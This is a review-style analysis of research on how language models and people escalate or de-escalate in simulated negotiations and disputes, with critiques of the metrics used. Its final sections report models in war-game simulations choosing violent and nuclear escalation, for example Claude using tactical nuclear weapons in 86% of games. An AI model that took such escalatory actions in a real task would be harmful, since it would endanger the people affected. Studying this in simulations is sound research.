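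Escalating more often did not reliably bring sellers a better result. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o mini's sellers outscored its buyers by about 34 points out of 100, but Claude's sellers scored 24 points less than its buyers, Gemini's 11 less and human sellers 6 less. Sellers escalated more than buyers in all four groups. For GPT-4o mini, the role coefficient implies that sellers were also less likely than buyers to leave the negotiation, with odds of staying about 6.6 times as high.

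### Walking away

A low escalation ratio does not guarantee a settlement. In their 2025 study, Kwon and colleagues compared 248 human dialogues with 250 from each of four models. The results include the average number of rounds, the share of dialogues in which someone walked away, and the average difference between the two speakers' scores:

| Speakers | Rounds | Walked away | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
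| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |

Gemini walked away four times as often as people did, even though its escalation ratio in the 2026 study was lower than theirs. The two studies used different versions of the prompt, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gemini's disputes often failed for reasons the ratio doesn't measure. One possible reason is its heavy use of Power. Another is deadlock, since two speakers can repeat incompatible proposals for many rounds without either making a competitive move.

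Claude's result is more consistent. Nobody walked away in the 2025 dialogues, and the 2026 study lists Claude's regression for walking away as not available, as it would if nobody had walked away there either. This could be a strength in a customer service agent, but it makes Claude a poor substitute for human disputants in research on impasses, because researchers would have no failed disputes to study.

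All the models had longer dialogues than people. According to the 2025 study's text, Claude's dialogues were the shortest among the models, but in its table GPT-4.1's were. The length of GPT-4.1's dialogues also varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.1 rounds, compared with 1.4 for Claude and 1.6 for people. Length was not closely related to failure, since Claude's dialogues were longer than GPT-4.1's but never ended in a walkout.

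The small difference between the two sides' scores in Gemini's dialogues may be a result of its impasses. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it could indicate overly balanced or less satisfying outcomes. But if they gave both sides the same score when someone walked away, more than half of Gemini's dialogues contributed a difference of zero. The average difference in settled disputes would then be about 29 points for Gemini and about 39 for humans, and most of Gemini's apparent balance would disappear.

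### The strategic behaviour gap

The 2025 study summarises how closely each model's mix of moves matches the human mix in a single number, the strategic behaviour gap. Lower scores are supposed to mean more human-like behaviour. Claude scored 0.018, Gemini 0.102, GPT-4.1 0.103 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.125.

The calculation starts with the proportions of the nine codes in each dialogue. It compares two dialogues using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when their proportions are identical and 1 when they have no codes in common. The gap is the absolute difference between two averages:

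gap = | average JSD between two human dialogues − average JSD between a model dialogue and a human one |

The average difference between two human dialogues was 0.127. Subtracting it makes sense because people differ from each other, and no model should be expected to match every person. However, the formula does not measure whether the model varies as people do, or whether its typical dialogue is like a typical human one.

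In a simplified example of the problem, half of human disputes are calm, with 10% competitive moves, and half are heated, with 30%. The divergence is *D* between a calm and a heated dispute, and zero between two disputes of the same type. Two human disputes chosen at random are of different types half the time, so their average divergence is *D*/2. A model that produces the same calm dialogue every time matches half of the human disputes perfectly and differs from the other half by *D*, so its average divergence from people is also *D*/2. Its gap is zero, the best possible score, although it never produces a heated dispute and its 10% rate of competitive moves is well below the human average of 20%.

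A model that always produced the human average of 20% would do worse. It would be closer to each type than the two types are to each other, with an average divergence of roughly *D*/4. Its gap would also be about *D*/4, so it would be penalised for being too close to the human centre.

The general rule is easier to see with squared distances, which JSD resembles when differences are small. Let *h* be the variance of the human dialogues, *m* the variance of the model's, and *d* the distance between their centres. The average squared distance is 2*h* between two human dialogues and *h* + *m* + *d*² between a model dialogue and a human one. The gap is therefore:

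gap = | h − m − d² |

A model whose centre and variance match the human ones correctly scores zero, but so does a model with no variance whose centre is one human standard deviation away. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't show the direction of the difference. Claude's score means that its average divergence from human dialogues was either 0.145 or 0.109. If it was 0.109, Claude's dialogues were closer to human dialogues than human dialogues were to each other.

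Researchers could fix this by also measuring the average divergence between two dialogues from the same model:

2 × model–human average − human–human average − model–model average

With squared distances, this equals 2*d*², so it is zero only when the centres coincide. In the example with the identical calm dialogues, it gives *D*/2 instead of zero. A separate comparison of the model–model average with the human value of 0.127 would show whether the model varies as much as people do.

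Dialogue length also affects the score. A short dispute has few coded moves, so their proportions vary more by chance, which raises the divergence between human dialogues. Gemini's dialogues were twice as long, so their proportions should vary less. Cutting every dialogue to the same number of moves before comparing them would remove this effect but would discard the end of the longer ones.

A model could match the human mix perfectly without responding to each message as people do. Claude had the most human-like mix by the 2025 measure, but in the 2026 dialogues it escalated less than half as often as people and was barely more competitive after a hostile message than after a calm one.

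## How personality and emotion prompts change the ratios

Prompting GPT-4o mini and Claude to be more agreeable lowered their escalation ratios, and prompting Claude to be more neurotic raised its ratio. Gemini's ratio barely changed with personality. Among people, no trait had a statistically significant effect on escalation or de-escalation, but the human estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects as large as the models'. Other researchers who gave models emotions, bargaining characters and conflict styles found large effects on outcomes such as who settles and at what price, but did not measure escalation.

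### The regression

Kwon and colleagues fitted one equation to each ratio, separately for people and for each model:

ratio = constant + Σ (b × own trait) + Σ (g × partner's trait) + r × role

Each sum runs over the Big Five traits, with a separate coefficient for each trait. Each speaker in each dialogue is one observation. The coefficient *b* for agreeableness estimates how many percentage points the ratio changes when the speaker is one step more agreeable and everything else in the equation stays the same. The equation includes the partner's traits because a speaker may escalate more just because the partner is more provoking.

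The table gives the coefficients for the speaker's own traits. An asterisk marks p < .05. The 95% intervals for people are derived from the published coefficients and p-values.

| Ratio | Own trait | People (95% interval) | GPT-4o mini | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Extraversion | +0.68 (−1.9 to +3.2) | +0.40 | +0.88 | +0.46 |
| Escalation | Agreeableness | −0.73 (−3.7 to +2.2) | −1.37* | −2.45* | +0.92 |
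| Escalation | Conscientiousness | −1.68 (−4.8 to +1.4) | +0.50 | −0.33 | +0.12 |
| Escalation | Neuroticism | +1.01 (−1.5 to +3.6) | +0.70 | +1.02* | −0.27 |
| Escalation | Openness | +0.56 (−2.6 to +3.7) | −0.04 | −0.25 | +0.09 |
| De-escalation | Extraversion | +2.84 (−0.9 to +6.6) | +0.45 | −0.41 | +4.13* |
| De-escalation | Agreeableness | −0.35 (−4.6 to +3.9) | +1.83* | 0.00 | +1.91 |
| De-escalation | Conscientiousness | −2.09 (−5.9 to +1.7) | +0.44 | −0.64 | −0.77 |
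| De-escalation | Neuroticism | −2.61 (−6.1 to +0.9) | −0.35 | −0.14 | +0.51 |
| De-escalation | Openness | +1.33 (−2.6 to +5.3) | +0.05 | +0.10 | +1.13 |

A step is not the same size for people and models. People have questionnaire scores, presumably on the usual scale from 1 to 5, while each model has one of six levels. Those levels probably run from 1 to 6, because the equation then predicts a competitive reciprocity of 26.2% for two Gemini speakers in the middle of every trait, close to the published average of 26.4%. If the levels ran from −3 to +3, it would predict 1.9%.

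Raising agreeableness from 1 to 6 would lower Claude's escalation ratio by about 12 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between its sellers and buyers. The same change would lower GPT-4o mini's escalation ratio by about 7 points, a third of the gap between its sellers and buyers, and raise its de-escalation ratio by 9. Raising extraversion from its lowest to its highest level would increase Gemini's de-escalation ratio by about 21 points. These figures are rough because the equation is linear, while the ratios cannot fall below zero. For a very agreeable Claude buyer with very low neuroticism, the equation predicts an escalation ratio of about −1%.

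The partner's extraversion also significantly affected two of the models. GPT-4o mini escalated more against extraverted partners (+1.56 per step), mostly by appealing to rules more often, while Gemini de-escalated more with them (+2.85).

The agreeable models mainly made fewer threats and accusations. Each step of agreeableness lowered the use of Power by 1.36 points in GPT-4o mini and 1.75 in Claude, and raised Interests by 2.41 and 2.99 points respectively. Appeals to rules fell slightly in Claude and did not change significantly in GPT-4o mini. An agreeable GPT-4o mini seller would still cite the no-refund policy, but would be less likely to call the buyer a liar. Part of the effect may come from the priorities in the prompt, since agreeable models also put more weight on an apology.

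The effect of agreeableness may vary between levels, which a straight-line fit would hide. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that adjectives such as "unkind" and "harsh" had large effects on how models worked together, while "kind" and "warm" changed little. The paper's explanation is that training has already made models about as cooperative as a prompt can make them. If the jersey disputes follow this pattern, the step from mildly to very disagreeable could raise escalation by much more than 2.45 points, and the step from mildly to very agreeable could have almost no effect. Estimating the effect of each of the six levels separately would test this with the existing dialogues.

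### Matching people by statistical significance

Kwon and colleagues treat a model as aligned with people on a ratio when the same traits significantly affect that ratio in both the model and people. Gemini meets this standard for escalation and Claude meets it for de-escalation, because in each case no trait has a significant effect in the model or in people. GPT-4o mini doesn't meet it for either ratio.

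The rule often conflicts with the estimates. Neuroticism raises escalation by nearly the same amount in Claude (1.02 points per step) and in people (1.01), but the effect is significant only in Claude (p = .024, against .436 for people), so it counts as a difference under the rule. For agreeableness and escalation, GPT-4o mini fails even though its estimate is the closest to the human one. Gemini passes, although its estimate has the opposite sign and is about as far from the human figure as Claude's. For extraversion and de-escalation, the human estimate is +2.84, yet Claude passes at −0.41 and Gemini fails at +4.13.

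The rule fails because a trait can have an effect and still miss significance when the data are noisy, as the human data are. In every row of the table, including agreeableness and escalation, the human interval contains all three models' estimates. For the partner's traits, 29 of the 30 model estimates also fall inside the human intervals. The exception is Gemini's +2.85 for a partner's extraversion, just above the human upper limit of about 2.6. Even that difference could be chance once Gemini's own uncertainty is included (p ≈ .09).

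However, an estimate inside a wide interval is weak evidence of a match. The human interval for agreeableness also includes no effect and a calming effect stronger than Claude's. If agreeableness lowered human escalation by 2.45 points per step, a sample this noisy would produce a significant result less than 40% of the time. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, would need more precise human estimates.

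Sample size also affects which models count as matching people under this rule. GPT-4o mini had 500 dialogues and the other models 250, so smaller effects could reach significance for GPT-4o mini. Kwon and colleagues report four significant trait effects on its competitive reciprocity, with p-values from .034 to .049, and none in people. With 250 dialogues and the same estimates, those p-values would have been about .13 to .16, and GPT-4o mini would have counted as matching people on this measure.

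Some of the significant results are probably due to chance. The equations for escalation and de-escalation contain 80 trait coefficients across people and the three models, so about four should have p-values below .05 even if personality had no effect, and seven do. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only two remain significant: agreeableness lowers escalation in Claude and raises de-escalation in GPT-4o mini. The full supplement has about 1,100 trait coefficients, so about 55 would fall below .05 by chance alone.

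The two speakers in a dialogue also affect each other, so their ratios are not independent. The margins of error for traits should still be roughly right, because neither procedure matched partners by personality. But the coefficients for a speaker's own traits and for the partner's traits can partly reflect the same effect. In people, for example, the competitive strategy ratio rises with both the speaker's extraversion and the partner's. If that ratio counts both speakers' moves together, as seems likely, these two results are the same finding.

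In a simpler comparison, highly extraverted speakers used Power about two percentage points more often than highly agreeable speakers, among both people and models. Power's share of moves was 6.2% for extraverted people and 4.5% for agreeable people, compared with 4.2% and 2.5% for Claude, 5.7% and 3.6% for GPT-4o mini, and 14.4% and 12.1% for Gemini. This only hints at a similarity between people and models, because the groups overlap (a speaker can be high in both traits) and Kwon and colleagues give no margins of error.

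### Errors in the published results

In the text of their study, Kwon and colleagues give the effect of agreeableness on GPT-4o mini's de-escalation as −1.83, which would mean that agreeable models calmed disputes less often. Their summary table and supplement both give +1.83. The positive figure is almost certainly right, because agreeableness also lowered GPT-4o mini's competitive reciprocity. The version published in the AAAI proceedings repeats the negative sign.

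A more serious problem affects Claude. The text and the summary table report no significant personality effects on its strategy ratios or reciprocity, and conclude that Claude matches people on competitive reciprocity. The supplement lists several:

| Claude's measure | Summary table | Significant traits in the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive strategy ratio | None | Own agreeableness −0.70, partner's agreeableness −0.79 |
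| Cooperative strategy ratio | None | Own agreeableness +0.89 |
| Competitive reciprocity | None | Own agreeableness −3.39, own neuroticism +2.96, partner's neuroticism −2.78 |
| Cooperative reciprocity | None | Own agreeableness +1.04, partner's agreeableness −0.87, partner's openness +0.59 |

Claude's role coefficients for these measures, where the summary table gives them, also differ from those in the supplement. The coefficients for people and the other two models match apart from rounding, so Claude's entries in the summary table may be left over from an earlier analysis. The AAAI version has the same entries. Claude's escalation and de-escalation results agree between the table and the supplement, so the main findings for those ratios stand.

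If the supplement is right, each step of agreeableness made Claude 3.4 percentage points less likely to reply competitively to a competitive turn, but had no effect on its de-escalation ratio. Claude de-escalated after about 98% of competitive turns, which left almost no room for improvement. Both results can be true if a reply with calm and competitive parts counts as both de-escalation and escalation. An agreeable Claude would then offer something calm about as often as a disagreeable one, but add an accusation less often.

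The findings on outcomes also contain duplicates. Kwon and colleagues report that neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer (−0.26) and that their partners were more likely to (+0.27). Both coefficients describe the same fact, because a dispute is settled when one side accepts the other's final offer. If one speaker is less likely to be the one who accepts, the other is more likely to be. Kwon and colleagues explain the two separately, suggesting that neurotic people hesitate to commit and that others may appease them. The study's claim that neuroticism best predicts human strategic outcomes appears to rest on this single result.

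The results on walking away are mirrored in the same way. In Gemini, neuroticism has a coefficient of −0.18 for the speaker and +0.18 for the partner, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as a sign that models leave when their partners' personalities differ from their own. But for two speakers with identical traits, the equations predict that each has a 50% chance of staying, averaged over the two roles, even for people, who rarely walked away. The regression therefore seems to cover only disputes that someone left and to predict which speaker left, so it can't show whether mismatched pairs fail more often.

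Agreeableness seems to affect final scores differently in models and people. Each step up in agreeableness lowered the score by 4.4 points out of 100 for GPT-4o mini, 4.5 for Gemini and 2.5 for Claude. The human estimate is +0.7, with an interval of about −2.6 to +4.0, so the figures for GPT-4o mini and Gemini lie well outside it. The most agreeable GPT-4o mini would score about 22 points less than the most disagreeable one. A researcher who used these models to study kind negotiators would probably conclude that kindness lowers scores, but there is no sign of this in the human disputes.

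### Emotions, bargaining characters and conflict styles

Prompts that name an emotion can have much larger effects than the Big Five adjectives. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of models haggle over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. They gave each buyer and seller one of six states (anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral) and ran all 36 pairings three times per product with each of five models and two budgets. Happy buyers reached a deal in 28.9% of negotiations, neutral buyers in 15.3% and angry buyers in 0.39%.

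The deal rates look low partly because half the negotiations could not succeed. In one budget condition, the buyer had only 80% of the wholesale cost, which was the seller's minimum price. In the other, the buyer had 20% more than the retail price. Happy buyers therefore closed up to 58% of the possible deals. Angry buyers rejected the seller in 87.2% of all negotiations. Even if they rejected every impossible deal, they also rejected at least 74% of the possible ones, although they had more than enough money to pay the asking price.

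The prompt for each emotion included advice on how to behave. The published advice for anger was to respond firmly and "resist aggressive discount requests", which makes more sense for a seller than a buyer. But the advice does not explain the result, because average deal rates barely changed when Luca and colleagues removed it and kept only the emotion. Those rates were about 0.4% for angry buyers and 29% for happy ones.

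Sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, by nearly 13% of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5% for happy ones. This resembles the finding in humans that anger can win concessions. But Luca and colleagues generally calculate price measures from completed deals only. If they did so here, the figure for anger comes from roughly 250 deals out of 63,000 negotiations, and those deals were probably unusual. In any case, angry buyers hardly ever bought at the lower prices.

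A competitive character without the anger did much better. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, ran 1,737 rounds of a game in which a seller with costs of 40 bargained with a buyer willing to pay up to 60. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. Six models played seven characters, including a control with no assigned personality:

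| Character | Wins as seller | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 63% |
| Cunning | 64% | 62% |
| Selfish | 51% | 55% |
| Desperate | 44% | 61% |
| Control | 33% | 48% |
| Cooperative | 16% | 42% |
| Altruistic | 15% | 44% |

The prompt for the competitive character described "a cutthroat negotiator who thrives on competition". Such a character would probably have a high escalation ratio in the jersey dispute, but Jeon and colleagues recorded only prices, wins and draws. The losses of cooperative and altruistic sellers fit the lower scores of agreeable models in the jersey dispute. Assigning a character changed prices almost twice as much in Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in GPT-4 Turbo.

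The results of the game and the haggling experiment are compatible. When a price negotiation has room for a deal, firmness helps a speaker who eventually settles, but the angry buyers did not settle. *Deal Me Maybe* also involves new purchases, where the buyer loses nothing by rejecting an offer. Neither experiment can show whether an angry or competitive model would answer a calm message with a threat, because polite and furious refusals affect the deal rate equally.

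Disputes provide a closer comparison. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI mediators, based 40 scenarios on real conflicts such as a hospital closure and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to play the disputants. Some prompts set a conflict style, such as competing, avoiding or accommodating, from the Thomas-Kilmann model, a common classification of how people handle conflict. Others told each disputant how emotionally reactive to be, on a scale from 0 (composed) to 1 (volatile).

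People who read pairs of conversations, in which one disputant was prompted to be more or less reactive, could usually pick the more reactive version. Their choice matched the prompt 87% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 80% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for the weakest of seven models, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence than a personality questionnaire filled in by the model, because people judged how the model behaved in a conflict. But they judged its general manner rather than its replies to particular moves.

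*SoCRATES* mainly measures how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator resolves. This fell by 19 to 64 points when the disputants had a competing style and by 14 to 67 when they had an accommodating one. Accommodating disputants presumably threaten each other less, so their drop is unlikely to reflect escalation. They may have left the mediator less to resolve, or given way on different issues without reaching a joint agreement. Yun and colleagues also track sudden falls in agreement during a conversation. This comes closer to measuring escalation, but agreement can also fall when a disputant calmly withdraws an offer, and a disputant can make a threat without changing position.

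*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) tested Big Five prompts in a buyer-seller conflict and a cooperative survival exercise. Highly agreeable models reached agreement in 20% of the conflicts, compared with about 10% for models low in extraversion or neuroticism. In the survival exercise, highly agreeable models reached agreement 90% of the time, and models low in agreeableness 70%. These figures are all multiples of ten, so each may come from only a few conversations. The study measured agreement and concessions, but not escalation.

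People and models can also reach similar outcomes through different conversations, as they did in a bargaining experiment cited in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which proposes using AI agents to study negotiation. Of the persona experiments described here, only the jersey study counted how often each speaker escalated or de-escalated.

A persona may also change how a model sounds without changing how others respond. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. They made messages more or less polite without changing the content, then replayed the game from that point. Across 4,335 replays, politeness did not change how much other models trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes survived correction for multiple tests. If the same is true in disputes, a rude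 persona will provoke its partner only when it also changes the moves, for example by replacing an offer with an accusation. Rudeness may matter more in an argument about a refund than in a game of deduction, so this needs separate testing.

### Whether a hostile persona lasts

If a hostile persona fades during a conversation, a ratio calculated over the whole dialogue will understate its initial effect. For example, a model prompted to be low in agreeableness might make threats in its first three replies and offer ordinary compromises afterwards.

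Personas weakened over time in several experiments. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews one in which Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself, and another in which instructions to debate made personas less stable.

Models can also adopt their partner's role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, mostly in commercial settings. Depending on the model and setting, an agent abandoned its role and mirrored the other side in up to 70% of conversations. Reasoning models still did this in 32.8% of cases. The problem appeared after about seven turns, and requiring structured replies reduced it to 9%. The jersey disputes, especially Gemini's, are long enough for this to matter. A seller who starts to argue for the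 buyer's refund would lower the escalation ratio, whatever personality the prompt assigned.

When models drift, they often move towards agreement. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama models held 362 debates without being told to agree. After three rounds, their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, and longer debates ended with even more similar positions. However, the score measures similarity of meaning, and two statements about the same topic can score as similar even when they reach opposite conclusions.

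*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) uses a clearer measure. Two copies of a model with opposing personas discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. Each reply ends with a decision that the other copy never sees, so researchers can tell a real change of position from a polite remark. The analysis includes only conversations that begin with disagreement, so the first change of position by either side always produces agreement. A fair test of drift would also include pairs that agree at the start and measure how often they come to disagree.

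Some hostile personas stay hostile until they end the conversation. The angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* usually rejected the seller after about six turns, before they had much time to soften. Their prompts told them to show anger throughout, which may have kept them hostile. Gemini also used Power frequently at every stage of the jersey dispute, so models do not always become more conciliatory. However, that result is an average over many personalities and not a test of a hostile one.

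Research on models' internal activity does not settle whether a model given a hostile persona keeps it throughout a dispute. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model has moved from its default character as a helpful assistant. Models drifted from that character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and rarely in those about coding. In some writing tasks, the model started far from the default and moved back towards it. A model with a hostile persona might do the same, but the conversations studied were not disputes.

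Kwon and colleagues could look for drift in their existing dialogues by estimating the trait effects separately for the first and second halves. If agreeableness lowers Claude's escalation by four points per step early on and by one point later, the persona is probably fading, although changes in the partner's behaviour as the dispute develops could produce the same result. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) avoids this problem by giving every model the same conversation history, of a chosen length, before each test question. In the jersey dispute, researchers could give agreeable and disagreeable sellers identical histories of two, six or twelve messages, followed by the same threat from the buyer. Any change in the gap between the sellers' replies would come from the length and content of the history rather than from a partner reacting differently to each seller.

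## Other measures of escalation and where they disagree

Different measures of escalation can disagree about which speaker or model escalates most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest escalation ratio in the jersey dispute, but in the team's 2025 dialogues it expressed more anger than people or any other model tested. Besides counting moves and scoring anger, researchers rate how a whole conversation changed, look for features that predict a destructive ending, and add up points for hostile actions in simulated international crises.

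### Anger over time

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* measured anger in KODIS by having GPT-4o divide a total weight of 1 for each message among seven labels: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, joy, compassion and neutral. The prompt included the earlier messages and a few examples the researchers had labelled by hand. Averaging the scores at each turn gives one curve for buyers and another for sellers.

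After the dispute, participants reported how much frustration each side had expressed. GPT-4o's average anger score for a dialogue had a correlation of 0.54 with these reports, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in them. T5, an older emotion model, had a correlation of only 0.29, and labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. These correlations test the average for a dialogue, not the score for each turn, but GPT-4o also matched 336 human ratings of 100 individual messages better than T5 did.

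The anger curves for settled and failed disputes separated almost immediately after the first round. They differ mainly in whether sellers returned the buyers' anger. Sellers who reached a settlement also began with more compassion, and their buyers expressed more compassion in return. Of the quarter of dialogues with the most reported frustration, 33% ended in an impasse, compared with 6% of the quarter with the least. However, participants reported their frustration after the dispute was over, and a failed negotiation may have made them remember it as more frustrating.

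An anger score can miss a politely worded threat. In one human dialogue, a buyer wrote, "I will be forced to report this to the Attorney General", and the seller walked away. The threat is a Power move, but its wording is formal and not openly angry. Because the seven weights must add up to 1, a message that expresses both fear and anger also gets a lower anger score than one that expresses only anger.

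Kwon and colleagues' 2025 study used a different scorer, a smaller language model trained to recognise emotions, and compared models with people in two ways. One is the anger magnitude gap, the absolute difference between a model's average area under the anger curve and the human average. Time is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each dialogue, so the area is roughly the dialogue's average anger score.

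The anger trajectory gap compares the shapes of the curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two series to find their best match, then adds up the remaining differences to get a distance. For example, anger scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 match scores of 0.9 and 0.2 perfectly, because the first two values can both pair with the same 0.9. The gap is the difference between the average distance from a model dialogue to a human one and the average distance between two human dialogues.

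The published gaps imply these averages:

| Speakers | Area under the anger curve | Distance from human trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 1.22 |

GPT-4.1 was closest to people on both measures. But a model can score well on the trajectory gap, as on the strategic behaviour gap, without varying as people do, and the models' anger did vary less. Longer dialogues can also produce larger distances because they have more differences to add up, and the published formula does not correct for this.

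Models that showed more anger did not reach an impasse more often. Claude never walked away, while Gemini, which showed less anger, did so in more than half of its dialogues. The classifier may be detecting something other than hostility, such as words about harm or insults that the models quote from their instructions.

Kwon and colleagues published a dialogue between two copies of Claude with a score for each message, and it gives some support to this suspicion. Its area is 0.66, close to Claude's average. In the three highest-scoring messages (0.98, 0.96 and 0.93), the speakers quote insults from the scenario, such as "LIAR AND A CROOK", to complain about them.

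Quoted insults cannot fully explain the result, because the area would still be 0.42, well above the human average, if those three messages had scored zero. A conciliatory offer that begins "I understand we both feel hurt" scored 0.83, and a polite message giving up the refund in return for an apology scored 0.87. Both mention what the other side wrote or said about the speaker. Rescoring the dialogues with the insults paraphrased would show how much the quotations affect the scores, and human ratings of the same messages would show whether readers find them angry.

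### Rating the whole dialogue

A judge model can read a complete conversation and give it one score. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) used this method to test whether a prompt could make AI assistants better at calming people down. Nonviolent communication is a way of discussing conflicts that emphasises feelings and needs over blame. The prompt told the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid guessing at other people's motives and ask questions before giving advice.

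The user, played by another model, complained about a conflict with someone else, such as an employee who had missed a deadline. After five turns, DeepSeek-V3 rated how the user had changed:

- **−2:** the user became hostile or refused to communicate
- **−1:** the user became more defensive or frustrated
- **0:** the user repeated the same grievances
- **+1:** the user acknowledged another perspective
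- **+2:** the user began to solve the problem collaboratively or regained control of their emotions

The next table shows the average over 500 conversations for each combination, first with a standard prompt and then with the nonviolent communication prompt. Sun and colleagues varied the user's resistance by changing the model that played the user, because they found larger models harder to calm.

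| Assistant | Low resistance | Medium resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | −0.53 → −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | −0.69 → −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −1.15 → −0.93 |

The new prompt helped in all nine combinations of assistant and user, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found an improvement in each. With the most resistant user, the prompt reduced the share of Mistral's conversations that escalated from 84% to 76%. But the user mattered far more than the prompt. With the standard prompt, Mistral scored about 2.3 points lower with the most resistant user than with the least resistant, while the new prompt never raised an assistant's score by more than about 0.2 points. The ranking of the assistants also depended on the user. Mistral was the best of the three with the first two users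 and the worst with the third.

The score measures the user's behaviour, not the assistant's, so an assistant can score badly for a calm reply if the user stays angry, or well if the user would have calmed down anyway. The judge compares only the start and end of the conversation, so it scores a steady improvement the same as an outburst followed by a recovery.

No people checked the ratings, and the published example raises doubts about them. Sun and colleagues report a score of −1 for the standard prompt and +2 for the new one in a scenario about a manager and an employee. In the transcripts printed for that scenario, both managers are furious at first, then decide on a non-confrontational conversation, and finally worry that the employee may not take it seriously. A human reader might reasonably give both transcripts the same score. The transcripts lack the threats of "consequences" that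 the main text attributes to the first manager, so they may come from a different run.

### Features that predict a destructive outcome

Another approach looks for features of a conversation that predict how it ends. In 2024, *What you say or how you say it?* used 191 features to predict destructive outcomes in 12,630 Reddit discussions and 1,200 conversations simulated by GPT-4. Of these features, 128 described how people expressed themselves and 63 described the content of the disagreement. This approach does not measure how often a speaker escalates.

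Expression predicted destructive outcomes more reliably than content in both settings, but the most important features differed. Turn-taking and how equally people took part were highly predictive on Reddit but not in the simulated conversations. One possible reason is that simulated speakers usually take turns in a fixed order and write messages of similar length, so these features vary too little to predict outcomes.

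The same problem would affect the jersey dispute even between people, because KODIS participants had to take turns and could not interrupt or send three angry messages in a row. Comparing models with KODIS therefore cannot show whether models reproduce these signs of a failing conversation.

Counting words can also give a different result from coding moves. Kwon and colleagues (2025) counted words in categories related to interests, rights and power, such as politeness and affiliation. Gemini's use of these words was closest to people's and Claude's was furthest, although Claude's mix of coded moves was by far the most human-like. The two measures can differ because a speaker can make a threat without typical words about power, and can use those words for other purposes.

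### Points for actions in simulated crises

Research on international crises usually scores what a model does, not what it says. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed list, which ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers gave each action a number of points:

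| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The points follow the formula 2ˣ − 4, where *x* runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear escalation. A nation's escalation score for a day is the sum of its points, and the researchers average this over nations. The results for the scenario with no initial conflict show how the score can disagree with a simple count of violent acts:

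| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |

On Rivera and colleagues' escalation score, GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although GPT-4 never used violence and Llama sometimes used nuclear weapons. Judging by the published counts, GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and posturing contributed at least 60% of its score. The score counts fifteen acts of posturing as much as one nuclear attack. The researchers also tried two other sets of weights, but any single total requires a decision about how many small provocations equal a large one.

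The score gives a violent action the same points whether a nation is invading its neighbour or fighting back, whereas the escalation ratio depends on what the other side did first.

Small changes to the set-up can also alter the score considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate more than the original ones. It averaged 6.37, below GPT-4's score in the earlier study. The average fell to 2.76 when they asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting, and to 3.33 when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

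Newer models have produced similar disagreements between measures. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games as opposing leaders. They chose from 30 actions described in words, to which Payne had assigned levels from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Three ways of reading the results each make a different model the most escalatory:

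- Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games: 86%, against 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2.
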